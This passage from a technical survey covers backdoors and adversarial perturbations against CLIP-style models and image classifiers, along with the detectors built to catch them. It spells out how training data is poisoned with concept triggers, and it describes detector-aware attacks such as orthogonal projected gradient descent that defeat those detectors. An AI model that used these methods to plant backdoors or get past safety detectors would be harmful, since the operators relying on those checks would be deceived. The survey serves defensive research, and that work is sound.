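The two attacks also threaten different operators. An operator who uses CLIP's original weights and worries about images that strangers upload does not face an attacker who controls the training. That attacker threatens operators who use a fine-tuned version from an unknown source, and a pixel check does not protect them.

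*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that ShrinkPad was even more effective when the backdoor trigger was a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that fools a model on many different images. This result does not support the idea that small perturbations get past the same defences as concept triggers, and is some evidence against it. However, the perturbation was still part of a backdoor, and an attacker without one might compute a perturbation that tolerates resizing.

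### A concept trigger that arrives through the pixels

*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest case in this literature to a direction perturbation, a backdoor called CAT (Concept-level Backdoor Attacks). CAT targets the concept scores from which a concept bottleneck model derives the class. The attacker takes some training images from outside the target class, overwrites a fixed group of their concept annotations and gives the images the target label, without changing the images themselves.

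For a dataset of bird photographs, the attacker overwrites 20 of 116 concepts. CAT chooses concepts that have little to do with the target class, so that changing them attracts less attention. It sets them all to 1 if most concepts are usually absent, or all to 0 if most are usually present. An improved version, CAT+, chooses one concept at a time and sets it to the value that makes the target class most likely among images with that value.

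With 10% of the training set poisoned, CAT+ succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% when the concepts were chosen at random. Clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.5%. Lai and colleagues state that they removed images of the target class from this test, so the doubt about the airplanes does not apply. However, they wrote the trigger directly into the concept scores, which someone submitting an image cannot do.

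Image2Trigger_c fills this gap. It is a neural network that takes a photograph x and produces an altered version x + δ, and its training minimises

L = L_concept + α L_sim.

The first term is small when the victim model's concept scores for the altered image match the trigger. The second is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and α sets its weight. The attack needs both a backdoor and a perturbation. The poisoned training data makes the 20 concept scores lead to the target class, and the perturbation produces those scores.

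The full attack, from photograph to wrong class, succeeded 53.3% of the time. It is unclear how much the backdoor contributed to that rate, because an ordinary adversarial attack can also change a classifier's answer. Testing the same altered images on a model without the backdoor would help clarify this.

Lai and colleagues call the perturbations largely imperceptible, citing a structural similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean identical images) and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels. That ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps per pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255, which is similar to commonly used perturbation budgets, although nothing caps the change to any single value. A change of this size is a strong signal by the standards of steganalysis. The PGD images in the experiment by Bonnet and colleagues had a typical change of about 0.2 steps, nearly 30 times smaller,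 and their network detected 93% of them. This comparison gives good reason to try a pixel check on Lai and colleagues' images, but it does not guarantee detection, because a generator can hide its changes in fine detail, where they are harder to detect.

One of the detection tests that Lai and colleagues ran used Neural Cleanse, which examines the model rather than its inputs. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pixel pattern that makes the model assign images to that class, and it flags the class as suspicious if the pattern is unusually small. It flagged classes 16 and 44, but the attack's real target was class 0.

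In the other test, three computer-vision experts and GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, tried to pick out 30 attacked samples among 60 by examining the concept representations rather than the perturbed photographs. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of attacked samples a judge finds with the share of flagged samples that were actually attacked. The experts scored 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06, and three runs of GPT-4V scored between 0.61 and 0.65. Flagging every sample would score 0.67, and no judge did noticeably better. The attacked concept scores evidently look plausible to a person reading them.

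A statistical check on the scores might still do better. If 20 unrelated concepts each appeared in one in five bird pictures, all 20 would appear together by chance in about one in 10¹⁴. Real concepts are correlated, and CAT+ can mix zeros and ones, so the trigger may be far less rare than that. But it can't be common in clean images, because the backdoor would then ruin the model's accuracy on them.

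### New pictures with no original

The attack by Zhang and colleagues generates new pictures of a particular object, such as one corgi or shoe, and needs neither a backdoor nor a small perturbation. They tested it on 26 objects with 30 target classes each, for a total of 780 attacks. For each object, they started with five or six photographs, generated 30 more with an image model, and trained a diffusion model on the collection. For each attack, they then generated ten candidate pictures and kept the best. ResNet50, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, ranked the target class first in 97.8% of cases. The rate was 59.2% when the diffusion model was trained on a single photograph. More freedom in pose and background evidently makes it easier to find a picture that both shows the object and fools the classifier.

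Part of the evidence for stealth comes from a user study in which five annotators compared the generated pictures with photographs of the original object. Under the more cautious of two selection rules, they judged that the pictures preserved the object in 96.5% of cases. The annotators were asked only whether both images showed the same item, not whether a picture looked manipulated or computer-generated. Their answers therefore show that the object is still recognisable, but not that people would fail to suspect the image. Zhang and colleagues also computed standard image-quality scores, most of which were slightly below those of the original photographs.

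They ran no detector, but they suggest in an appendix that tools for recognising AI-generated images, including frequency analysis, could serve as countermeasures. For unaltered photographs, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. That equality does not hold for these pictures, because a diffusion model produced every pixel.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the pictures made to fool ResNet50 on other classifiers, and none of these classifiers ranked the target class first in more than 2.8% of cases. An operator might therefore detect attacks by running a second network alongside ResNet50, since the two would seldom agree on the attacker's class. But the researchers did not measure how often the same networks disagree about harmless pictures.

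## The case for checking the model's response to the image

A direction perturbation changes the model's answer only by moving the image's features. In the horse and zebra example, the model answers "zebra" once v(x + δ) · (t_zebra − t_horse) is positive. An attacker who hides every changed pixel in the texture of the horse's coat still has to move the embedding far enough to make this product positive. Supporters of response checks therefore look for the attack in feature space.

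The shift alone does not identify an attack, because the features of genuine zebra photographs also lie on the zebra side of the boundary. Without the original image, the filter also cannot measure how far the features have moved. It needs another way to tell attacked images from clean ones. Detectors either compare the image's features with those of clean images or measure how the features change when the filter alters the image slightly.

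### Earlier detectors for image classifiers

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017, reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths it, then compares the model's predictions before and after. Suppose the model gives an attacked image of a horse probabilities of 10% for horse, 88% for zebra and 2% for donkey, and gives the simplified copy 75%, 20% and 5%. The absolute differences add up to 1.36, out of a possible 2. A clean image might change from 94%, 4% and 2% to 91%, 6% and 3%, a total difference of 0.06. A threshold between these values would flag the attacked image.

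In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues used the position of the features instead. Their detector relies on the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the feature vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of clean features. As in the low-variance test on pixels, a movement counts for more in directions where clean images vary little.

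A later comparison suggests that this detector depends heavily on tuning. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested it on four classifiers in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, using Tiny-ImageNet images and an ε of 8/255. For ResNet34, a convolutional network, the AUC for PGD was 91.5% when they tuned the detector for PGD and 13.1%, far below chance, when they did not. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the AUC was above 97% either way.

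Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and colleagues applied to adversarial images in 2018, uses the distances r_1 to r_k from an image's features to its k nearest clean neighbours. The estimate is

LID = −k / Σ_j log(r_j / r_max),

where r_max is the largest of these distances. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4, it is 7.6. A high value means that there are few clean images close by and that their number grows quickly with distance. This can happen when an attack pushes the features out of the region that clean images occupy.

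### Distances in a vision-language model's feature space

All three methods were designed for ordinary classifiers. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies geometric measures to CLIP and related models. It uses the same measures as their earlier GAD-VLP (2025) and adds a theoretical explanation of why the measures should work.

The explanation starts from an uneven feature space. Within their cone, CLIP's image embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. One way to measure this is the effective rank. The singular values of the embedding matrix, which give its strength along each main direction, are scaled to add up to one. The effective rank is then

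exp(−Σ_i σ_i log σ_i).

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while one value of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give about 1.2. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found lower normalised effective ranks in vision-language models than in a ResNet-50 classifier. They argue that attacks push features into directions that clean images hardly use, which increases the expected distance between an attacked image and a randomly chosen clean one.

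A short calculation shows when this holds. If an attack moves an embedding z by η, its average squared distance to random clean embeddings with mean μ changes by

‖η‖² + 2η · (z − μ).

The last term is zero if the movement is perpendicular to z − μ, so the distance always grows. But if the attack moves the embedding towards the mean, the term is negative and the image can end up closer to the others. For an embedding that starts 0.8 from the mean and moves 0.3, the squared distance rises by 0.09 if the movement is perpendicular and falls by 0.39 if it points straight at the mean. The theory therefore describes a tendency across many attacked images, not a guarantee for each one.

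GeoDetect can measure the deviation in four ways: the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, the density of clean embeddings around the image, the Mahalanobis distance, or the LID. Each of the first three gives a single score from the image encoder's output, and the operator chooses a threshold. For LID, the detector collects one value per layer and combines the values with logistic regression, a linear classifier. For vision-language models that merge image and text in a further encoder, GeoDetect also measures the LID of the merged features.

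Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistently high AUCs for the detector across several models, for both classification and retrieval. It doesn't change the protected model, but its operator needs clean reference images and a set of attacked images for choosing the threshold or fitting the classifier.

### Response profiles

A distance summarises the whole embedding without using any text. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead compare the image with 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector calculates its 43 numbers from the resulting similarities, s_1 to s_70.

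Most of the numbers describe the groups. For each group, the detector records the total of the positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the maximum, which gives 28 numbers across all the groups. Two more show whether the image matches one group clearly or several about equally.

Eight numbers come from a graph in which each prompt is linked to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings. The graph energy is

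E = Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j)²,

where the sum covers each linked pair once and A_ij is the strength of the link. Suppose "a dog" and "a puppy" are linked with a strength of one. If an image's similarities to them are 0.27 and 0.26, the pair contributes 0.0001. If an attack lowers the second similarity to 0.20, the contribution rises to 0.0049, which is 49 times as much. Other graph features look for prompts that disagree with their neighbours, or replace part of each similarity with its neighbours' average and measure how much the list changes.

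For each of the image's two strongest groups, a residual measures how unusual the group's prompt similarities are. It is a squared Mahalanobis distance calculated on those similarities rather than on the full embedding. Two stability features compare the image with copies that the filter has slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. One is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings, and the other is the average change in the 70 prompt similarities.

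The remaining number is the length of the image embedding. As the paper defines it, this is always 1 because the embedding has already been scaled to that length. It can help only if the software uses the unscaled embedding.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three CLIP-style models on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, MI-FGSM adds momentum to repeated gradient steps, and Flow warps the image instead of adding noise. The AUCs in the last column are based only on the highest class probability, without general prompts.

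| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.87% | – | 89.95% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58% | 95.07% | 92.59% |
| C&W | 99.59% | 90.35% | 70.39% |
| Flow | 99.91% | 96.60% | 94.04% |
| AutoAttack | 99.01% | 97.84% | 94.37% |

Across all three datasets and models, a detector trained only on PGD attacks had an AUC between 90.1% and 99.8% on the other attacks. The results for Flow, which warps the image, are especially useful because pixel checks may be weak against warps.

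The table understates how well the simple confidence score did. On Tiny-ImageNet, the score beat the full detector in six of fifteen combinations of model and attack, even though the detector had trained on that attack. With ViT-B/16, its AUC was at least 99.4% for every attack. The score probably did well because Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, which spread out the model's probability on clean images, while a strong attack pushes it towards one wrong class.

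*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits this explanation. After an attack made CLIP classify a photograph of a valley as a "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the image's similarity to that label was abnormally high compared with the usual pattern across words. Some of the evidence for response checks may therefore come from attacks that go much further than they need to. An attack that stopped just past the class boundary would produce a less abnormal similarity.

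The confidence score was much less reliable on STL-10, where its AUC fell as low as 58.3%. The full detector's AUC never fell below 95% on that dataset when it was trained and tested on the same attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Features | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Groups only | 94.69% | 74.10% |
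| Groups and residuals | 95.29% | 76.45% |
| Groups and graph | 96.71% | 83.95% |
| Groups and stability | 97.78% | 88.25% |
| Groups, graph and stability | 98.55% | 92.20% |
| All | 98.70% | 92.85% |

The two stability features improved detection more than the eight graph features did. Once both were present, the residuals added less than one percentage point to the detection rate. The embedding's reaction to small changes therefore seems more informative than how unusual its prompt similarities are, at least for this attack.

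### A common direction under transformations

The reaction to small changes also has a direction. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* presents a way to measure how consistently transformations move an image's features one way:

1. Make 31 altered copies of the image by cropping and flipping it, adding noise, blurring it, compressing it or reducing its colours.
2. Keep the 16 copies for which CLIP's class probabilities are most concentrated.
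3. For each copy, subtract the features f_0 of the submitted image from the copy's features f_i.
4. Average these displacements and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction d.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between each displacement and d, and average the results.

The result is the directional bias score. Suppose the features have two dimensions and three copies of an attacked image have displacements of (−3, 1), (−4, 0) and (−3, −1). The average direction is (−1, 0), and the score is 0.97. For a clean image with displacements of (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −2), the score is 0.14. The researchers treat an image as attacked if its score exceeds 0.8. They chose this threshold on ImageNet and found that detection was stable at similar values.

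The researchers explain that the direction is common because the transformations partly remove the attack. Cropping and blurring change a picture in very different ways, but both disturb a carefully aligned perturbation, so the features move back towards their original position. The researchers checked this using the original images. On five datasets attacked with PGD at an ε of 4/255, the direction d had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the direction back to the clean image's features.

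This supports the view that the trace lies in the model's response, although the strength of the trace depends on the size of the attack. In a simplified model, every transformation moves the features a distance a back along the attack's direction. It also moves them a distance b in a direction of its own, perpendicular to all the others. With k copies, the score is

S = √((a² + b²/k) / (a² + b²)).

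For a clean image, the common movement a is zero and 16 copies give a score of 0.25. To reach the threshold of 0.8, a has to be about 1.3 times b. If a is half of b, the score is 0.5 and the image passes.

An attacker could therefore avoid detection with a smaller move in feature space, provided it still changes the answer. For a broader set of attacks, including FGSM, C&W and AutoAttack, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.6. This would make sense if some of those attacks left less movement to undo, although the paper doesn't give that reason.

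### A separate CLIP model as the detector

The detectors described so far examine features from the model under attack. A⁴D, a method by Krakover and colleagues, uses CLIP to protect other classifiers without querying them. It compares each image with ten descriptions of damage, such as "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

The operator calculates the ten similarities for 200 clean images and scales each description's values to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of the scaled similarities that varies most across these images. For a new image with scaled similarities u, the score is u · w, where w contains the weights.

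Krakover and colleagues compared A⁴D with a wavelet-based estimate of image noise. The table gives AUCs on Tiny-ImageNet for four classifiers. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks.

| Classifier | PGD: A⁴D | PGD: wavelet | C&W: A⁴D | C&W: wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 97.4% | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
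| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 95.1% | 77.3% | 50.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 87.3% | 62.8% | 50.4% |

A⁴D did well on PGD but was much weaker on C&W and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges in the picture more closely, while those from the other attacks look more like random noise. CLIP is more sensitive to random noise. The steganalysis network SRNet caught most C&W images on ImageNet, so checking the model's response is not always better than checking the pixels. However, the two tests used different images and classifiers, and SRNet had been trained on attacked images.

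A⁴D only indirectly supports looking in feature space, because the attacker needs to move the protected classifier's features, not those of the separate CLIP model. CLIP's embedding changes because the pixels contain noise-like patterns, which also supports the view that the attack can be detected from the pixels. CLIP therefore works much like a pixel check that uses a large pretrained network.

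The method is "zero-shot" in that it doesn't train on attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues did use such images to design it. They chose the descriptions by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set. The description "A noisy image" sounds plausible but barely separated attacked from clean images. They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the ten similarities.

For DeiT-Small, the published validation results are identical to the main results for all seven attacks, which suggests that both came from the same images. The results for the other classifiers are a fairer test. A⁴D's average AUC was 92.5% for Wide-ResNet and 93.3% for ResNet34, about the same as for DeiT-Small, but only 85.0% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

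### Repair instead of detection

If the filter can estimate the direction back to the clean image, it can also try to undo the attack. The defence in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* does this for images whose score exceeds the threshold. It moves their features along the estimated direction, d, by 2.5 times the length of the average displacement. This raised mean accuracy on attacked images to 92.1%, from 34.8% when the defence only averaged the transformed features. The transformations alone apparently undo only part of the attack.

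The repaired model can be more accurate on attacked images than the original CLIP is on clean ones. With ViT-B/16 and ten specialised datasets, it classified 93.8% of PGD images correctly, while the original CLIP classified 67.9% of clean images correctly. This happens because the attack uses the true label, and each step moves the image away from the text vector of that class, as the gradient formula showed. Reversing the movement can therefore lead to the right answer even when CLIP misclassified the clean image.

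A real attacker may not supply this information. When the attack used CLIP's own predictions as labels, accuracy after repair was 66.8% on six of the datasets, compared with 67.5% on clean images. The 66.8% is still a strong result, and a better guide to what repair can achieve than the 93.8%.

CLIPure, the method of Zhang, Bi and colleagues, repairs every image without first checking whether it was attacked. Its simpler version moves the image embedding in ten steps to increase its cosine similarity to the text embedding of an incomplete sentence, "a photo of a .". The idea is that clean images match a general description of a photograph better than attacked ones do. CLIP then classifies the new embedding as usual.

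Under AutoAttack, CLIPure was 91.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) and 72.6% accurate on ImageNet (ε = 4/255). On clean images, its accuracy was 95.6% and 76.3%, respectively. CLIP without the repair misclassified every attacked image in both tests.

The geometry makes these results difficult to explain. The gradient of a cosine similarity is a combination of the two vectors involved, so every step stays in the plane of the image embedding v and t̄. The final embedding has the form av + bt̄, and its score for class k is proportional to

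a(v · t_k) + b(t̄ · t_k).

The second term depends on the image only through b. If a and b were similar for all images, the repair would only favour some classes over others. Favouring them strongly enough to reverse a successful attack would normally also change the answers for many clean images, but clean accuracy hardly changed.

Either a and b differ greatly between clean and attacked images, or the extra steps prevent AutoAttack from finding an effective perturbation. In the second case, the accuracy would partly measure a weakness of the attack rather than successful repair. CLIPure therefore gives less evidence of a detectable trace than its accuracy suggests.

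Repair also doesn't alert the operator to an attempted attack. An operator who wants an alarm could compare the model's answers before and after repair. *TTP* (Test-Time Padding) first detects attacked images and then adapts the model to them, which protects clean images from unnecessary repair if the detection is accurate.

### What changes when the attacker aims at a named concept

The tests of response profiles, A⁴D and the common direction all use attacks meant to make a classifier give a wrong answer. These attacks are direction perturbations, as the gradient formula showed, but their directions depend on the differences between classes. The results may also apply to attacks along the direction for a concept such as "striped", depending on the trace each detector uses.

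Fragility under transformations is the property most likely to carry over to feature-space perturbations. Blurring and compression disturb the many small pixel changes that make up a perturbation, whatever its target. The direction back to the clean image would be different, but the filter doesn't need to know it in advance to compute the directional bias score. A concept with a smooth pixel gradient could be an exception. For example, a uniform yellow tint would survive blurring and cropping, so there would be little common movement to measure.

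Distance-based detection may work less well when an attack moves features along a concept vector. The Mahalanobis distance is large when features move in directions along which clean images hardly vary. But a concept vector usually comes from the difference between two sets of natural images, so natural images must vary along it. If their standard deviation along "striped" is 0.15, a move of 0.3 is only two standard deviations, and many clean photographs have equally extreme values. The attack would be easier to detect if it also moved the features in unusual directions. This can happen because the attacker controls only the pixels and may optimise only the movement along the concept vector.

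Response profiles depend on the choice of prompts. If an attack moves the embedding by Δ, the similarity to a prompt with embedding t changes by t · Δ. With 70 prompts in a space of 512 dimensions, many directions change none of the similarities. The "striped" direction is unlikely to be one of them, because stripes affect how well an image matches several animals and objects, but the effect could be small. An operator worried about particular concepts could add prompts for them. The average similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered copies doesn't depend on the prompts and could still reveal the attack.

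Class confidence is the least suitable trace for this purpose, because it could miss class-preserving attacks like the one by Peng and colleagues.

### Why a concept trigger may produce an ordinary response

Concept triggers don't depend on fragile pixel patterns. If a backdoored classifier labels a duck "boat" because of the water around it, a blurred or compressed copy still shows the water and should receive the same label. Feature squeezing would find little difference between the predictions, and the features would not shift back to an earlier position because the image was never perturbed. A crop that removes the water could change the label, but cropping a harmless photograph can also change its label by removing the main object.

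Measuring distances between features may not help either. C²Attack retrains most of the image encoder on examples that pair conspicuous water with the label "boat", so the duck's features may lie among those of genuine boats. If the operator passes clean reference photographs through the same encoder, the ones with conspicuous water may also land among the boats, which would make the duck look even less unusual.

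Hu and colleagues tested SCALE-UP, a response check, directly against concept triggers. It failed to stop C²Attack, which fits this reasoning. The result does not show how the newer detectors would perform, because they measure different properties. The experiments on response profiles, A⁴D and the common direction did not include backdoors.

Response profiles could still help an operator who compares the backdoored classifier with a clean model. A clean CLIP model should match the duck photograph with the animal prompts, which would conflict with the backdoored classifier's answer of "boat", a vehicle. This check would miss a backdoor that changes one animal label to another, since both labels belong to the same group. It could also raise false alarms for photographs that show both an animal and a vehicle.

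## Attackers who know the detector, and the cost of false alarms

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on perturbations computed to fool the model, without accounting for the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation. When Bonnet and colleagues did this, detection by their steganalysis network fell steeply.

### One objective with two terms

Let L be the classification loss and D the detector's score, which is high for suspicious images. A detector-aware attack solves

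minimise −L(x + δ, y) + λ D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Lowering −L pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and lowering λD makes the image look clean. To move the image along a concept direction instead, the attacker replaces L with the projection c · v(x + δ). The attacker can use the same projected gradient descent as before, because most detectors also have gradients that can be computed. If a detector includes a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step.

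The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the detector flags the image, and if it is too large, the image looks clean but the model still classifies it correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the choice by working on one goal at a time. While the model is still right, the attacker follows the classification gradient g, but first removes the part that would change the detector's score. If h is the gradient of that score, the step becomes

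g′ = g − (g · h / h · h) h.

With g = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the step is (0, 4), which is four fifths as long as g and, to first order, leaves the detector's score unchanged. When the model misclassifies the image but the detector flags it, g and h swap roles. The method evaded four previously unbroken detectors, including SPAM, a steganalysis test that checks pixels.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

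In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

One of the detectors was a second neural network trained to recognise attacked images. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class for "attacked", and ran their usual attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, and the average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. For a closely related detector, they trained a copy on different data and attacked the copy. 98% of the resulting images fooled the real system, so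 keeping the detector's weights secret hardly helped.

Another detector measured how densely clean images surround an image in feature space, which is also one of the measures in GeoDetect. The attack on it added the term

max(−log KDE(x̃) − m, 0),

where KDE is the estimated density and m is the median of −log KDE for clean images. The term drops to zero once the altered image looks more typical than half of the clean ones, so the attacker spends no effort on making it suspiciously typical. On digits, the average perturbation had to grow to 3.81, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, no special attack was necessary, because 80% of attacked images already had a higher density than their originals.

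In a third case, a defence blurred every image before classification. Blurring is a fixed calculation on neighbouring pixels, so it is equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network, and an attack on the extended network needed no larger perturbation than before. An attacker who knows which transformations a detector checks, such as blurs or shifts, can likewise add the image's stability under them to the attack's objective.

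The most resistant detector switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the predictions agreed. The first attack designed to evade it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a badly scaled objective and replaced it with the average loss over several random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 it needed a perturbation about five times as large, which was still imperceptible.

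The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack later also broke feature squeezing, which was not among the ten.

### Tramèr's reduction

Breaking detectors one by one does not show that the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt that it will work. The paper treats the detector and the classifier as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x.

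From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the system accepts the unaltered image x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search returns also lies within ε/2 of x̂, so it lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier's answer is right.

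Suppose the system is robust at 8/255 and an attacker changes a photograph of a horse by 4/255. The system rejects the altered photograph, and the classifier searches for an accepted picture within another 4/255. It may not recover the original, but any picture it finds is within 8/255 of the original, so the system must label it "horse". Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one.

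The search covers every possible small change to an image with perhaps 150,528 values, so nobody could run this classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by using more computing time at prediction. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. So a claim that a detector is far more robust at ε than the best classifiers are at ε/2 either amounts to a breakthrough in classification or is wrong. This conclusion is a judgement about plausibility and not part of the proof.

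Of 14 published detectors, 12 came with claims that implied a more robust classifier than any known. For example, the claims for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of size 10/255, where the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

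GeoDetect's standard results fail the same check. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional CLIP model and an ε of 8/255, its nearest-neighbour version caught at least 95% of attacked images without a false alarm. If that held for every perturbation within the budget, the constructed classifier's accuracy under attack at 4/255 would be at most five percentage points below CLIP's clean accuracy. That would be remarkable for a model never trained to resist attacks.

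The theorem does not prove that robust classification is impossible or rule out a fast detector whose matching classifier is too slow to run. A detector may also catch nearly every attacker who doesn't know about it, since the definition of robustness covers all perturbations, not only those people try. Some detection is possible even against all perturbations. One detector with a mathematical guarantee achieves 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the 39% that a guaranteed classifier achieves at 4/255.

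The theorem covers direction perturbations because they have a budget and a distance. The "label" could even be a yes-or-no answer to whether the animal is striped, as long as a correct answer exists. The theorem does not cover patches, because their size is usually measured by the area they cover, which does not add up the way distances do. It also does not cover concept triggers, because there is no altered image whose distance from an original could be measured.

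### Detector-aware tests of recent detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared response profiles, which summarise an image's similarities to general prompts, with four measures of position in feature space. They generated separate attacks for each detector and included the detector in the optimisation. The AUCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: C&W | CIFAR-10: Flow | STL-10: PGD | STL-10: C&W | STL-10: Flow |
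|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| Density | 72.8% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| LID | 68.4% | 66.8% | 61.7% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 62.7% |

The 82.4% for PGD on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable to the 98.87% from the standard test. The comparison above used a different version of the image encoder, different sample sizes and a different validation procedure, so part of the 16-point difference may not come from the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

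The true loss could also be larger. The paper states that the attack includes "detector-aware optimization" but doesn't give its objective, weight λ or number of steps, or report how often the attacked images still fooled the classifier. Given the experience with random networks in 2017, an attack described this briefly is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The lead over the other detectors may also be due to a less successful attack on response profiles, because a profile of 43 numbers from several copies of an image is harder to optimise against than a single distance.

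An AUC of 82.4% is also less useful than it sounds. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to catching about 37% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about 22% for nearest neighbours. The assumption is rough, but on the standard test it predicts 93.4% for the full detector, close to the published 92.85%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe their attack on GeoDetect more fully. It subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's main objective, and the attacker knows everything except which clean reference images the detector will use. They ran it on image–text retrieval, where the model matches photographs with captions. For a CLIP vision transformer and an attack on the image alone, the AUCs were:

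| Measure and dataset | Ordinary attack | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, Flickr30k | 100% | 61.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, COCO | 100% | 68.4% |
| LID, Flickr30k | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| LID, COCO | 99.98% | 83.8% |

They call the detector robust in this setting, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The defender couldn't fix the below-chance result of 31.6% by reversing the rule, because an attacker could stop changing the input once its score was typical, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did.

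Some of the attacks were also too weak. For ALBEF, a model that uses an additional encoder to merge image and text, the AUC of LID on Flickr30k rose from 74.3% to 89.8% when one of the attacks was adapted to the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the ordinary attack, so 89.8% cannot be the worst case. The detector-aware test used smaller reference batches for this model, which may explain part of the rise.

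*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test. Its detector is for ordinary image classifiers and needs only clean images for training. The detector uses small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. A second score measures how much the prediction changes under learned transformations, relative to the change in the features. Together, the two scores reached an AUC of 99.99% against ordinary AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10.

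Yun and colleagues then used the two-term objective with an ε of 8/255 and three values of λ. They counted the attack as successful only if the model was wrong and the detector raised no alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack succeeded on 77% to 79% of the images that the model had classified correctly. Orthogonal projected gradient descent succeeded on 66%, so the two-term objective gave the stronger attack here. Against SPAM, the orthogonal method succeeded on all images at 8/255 and on 98.8% at a smaller budget of 0.01.

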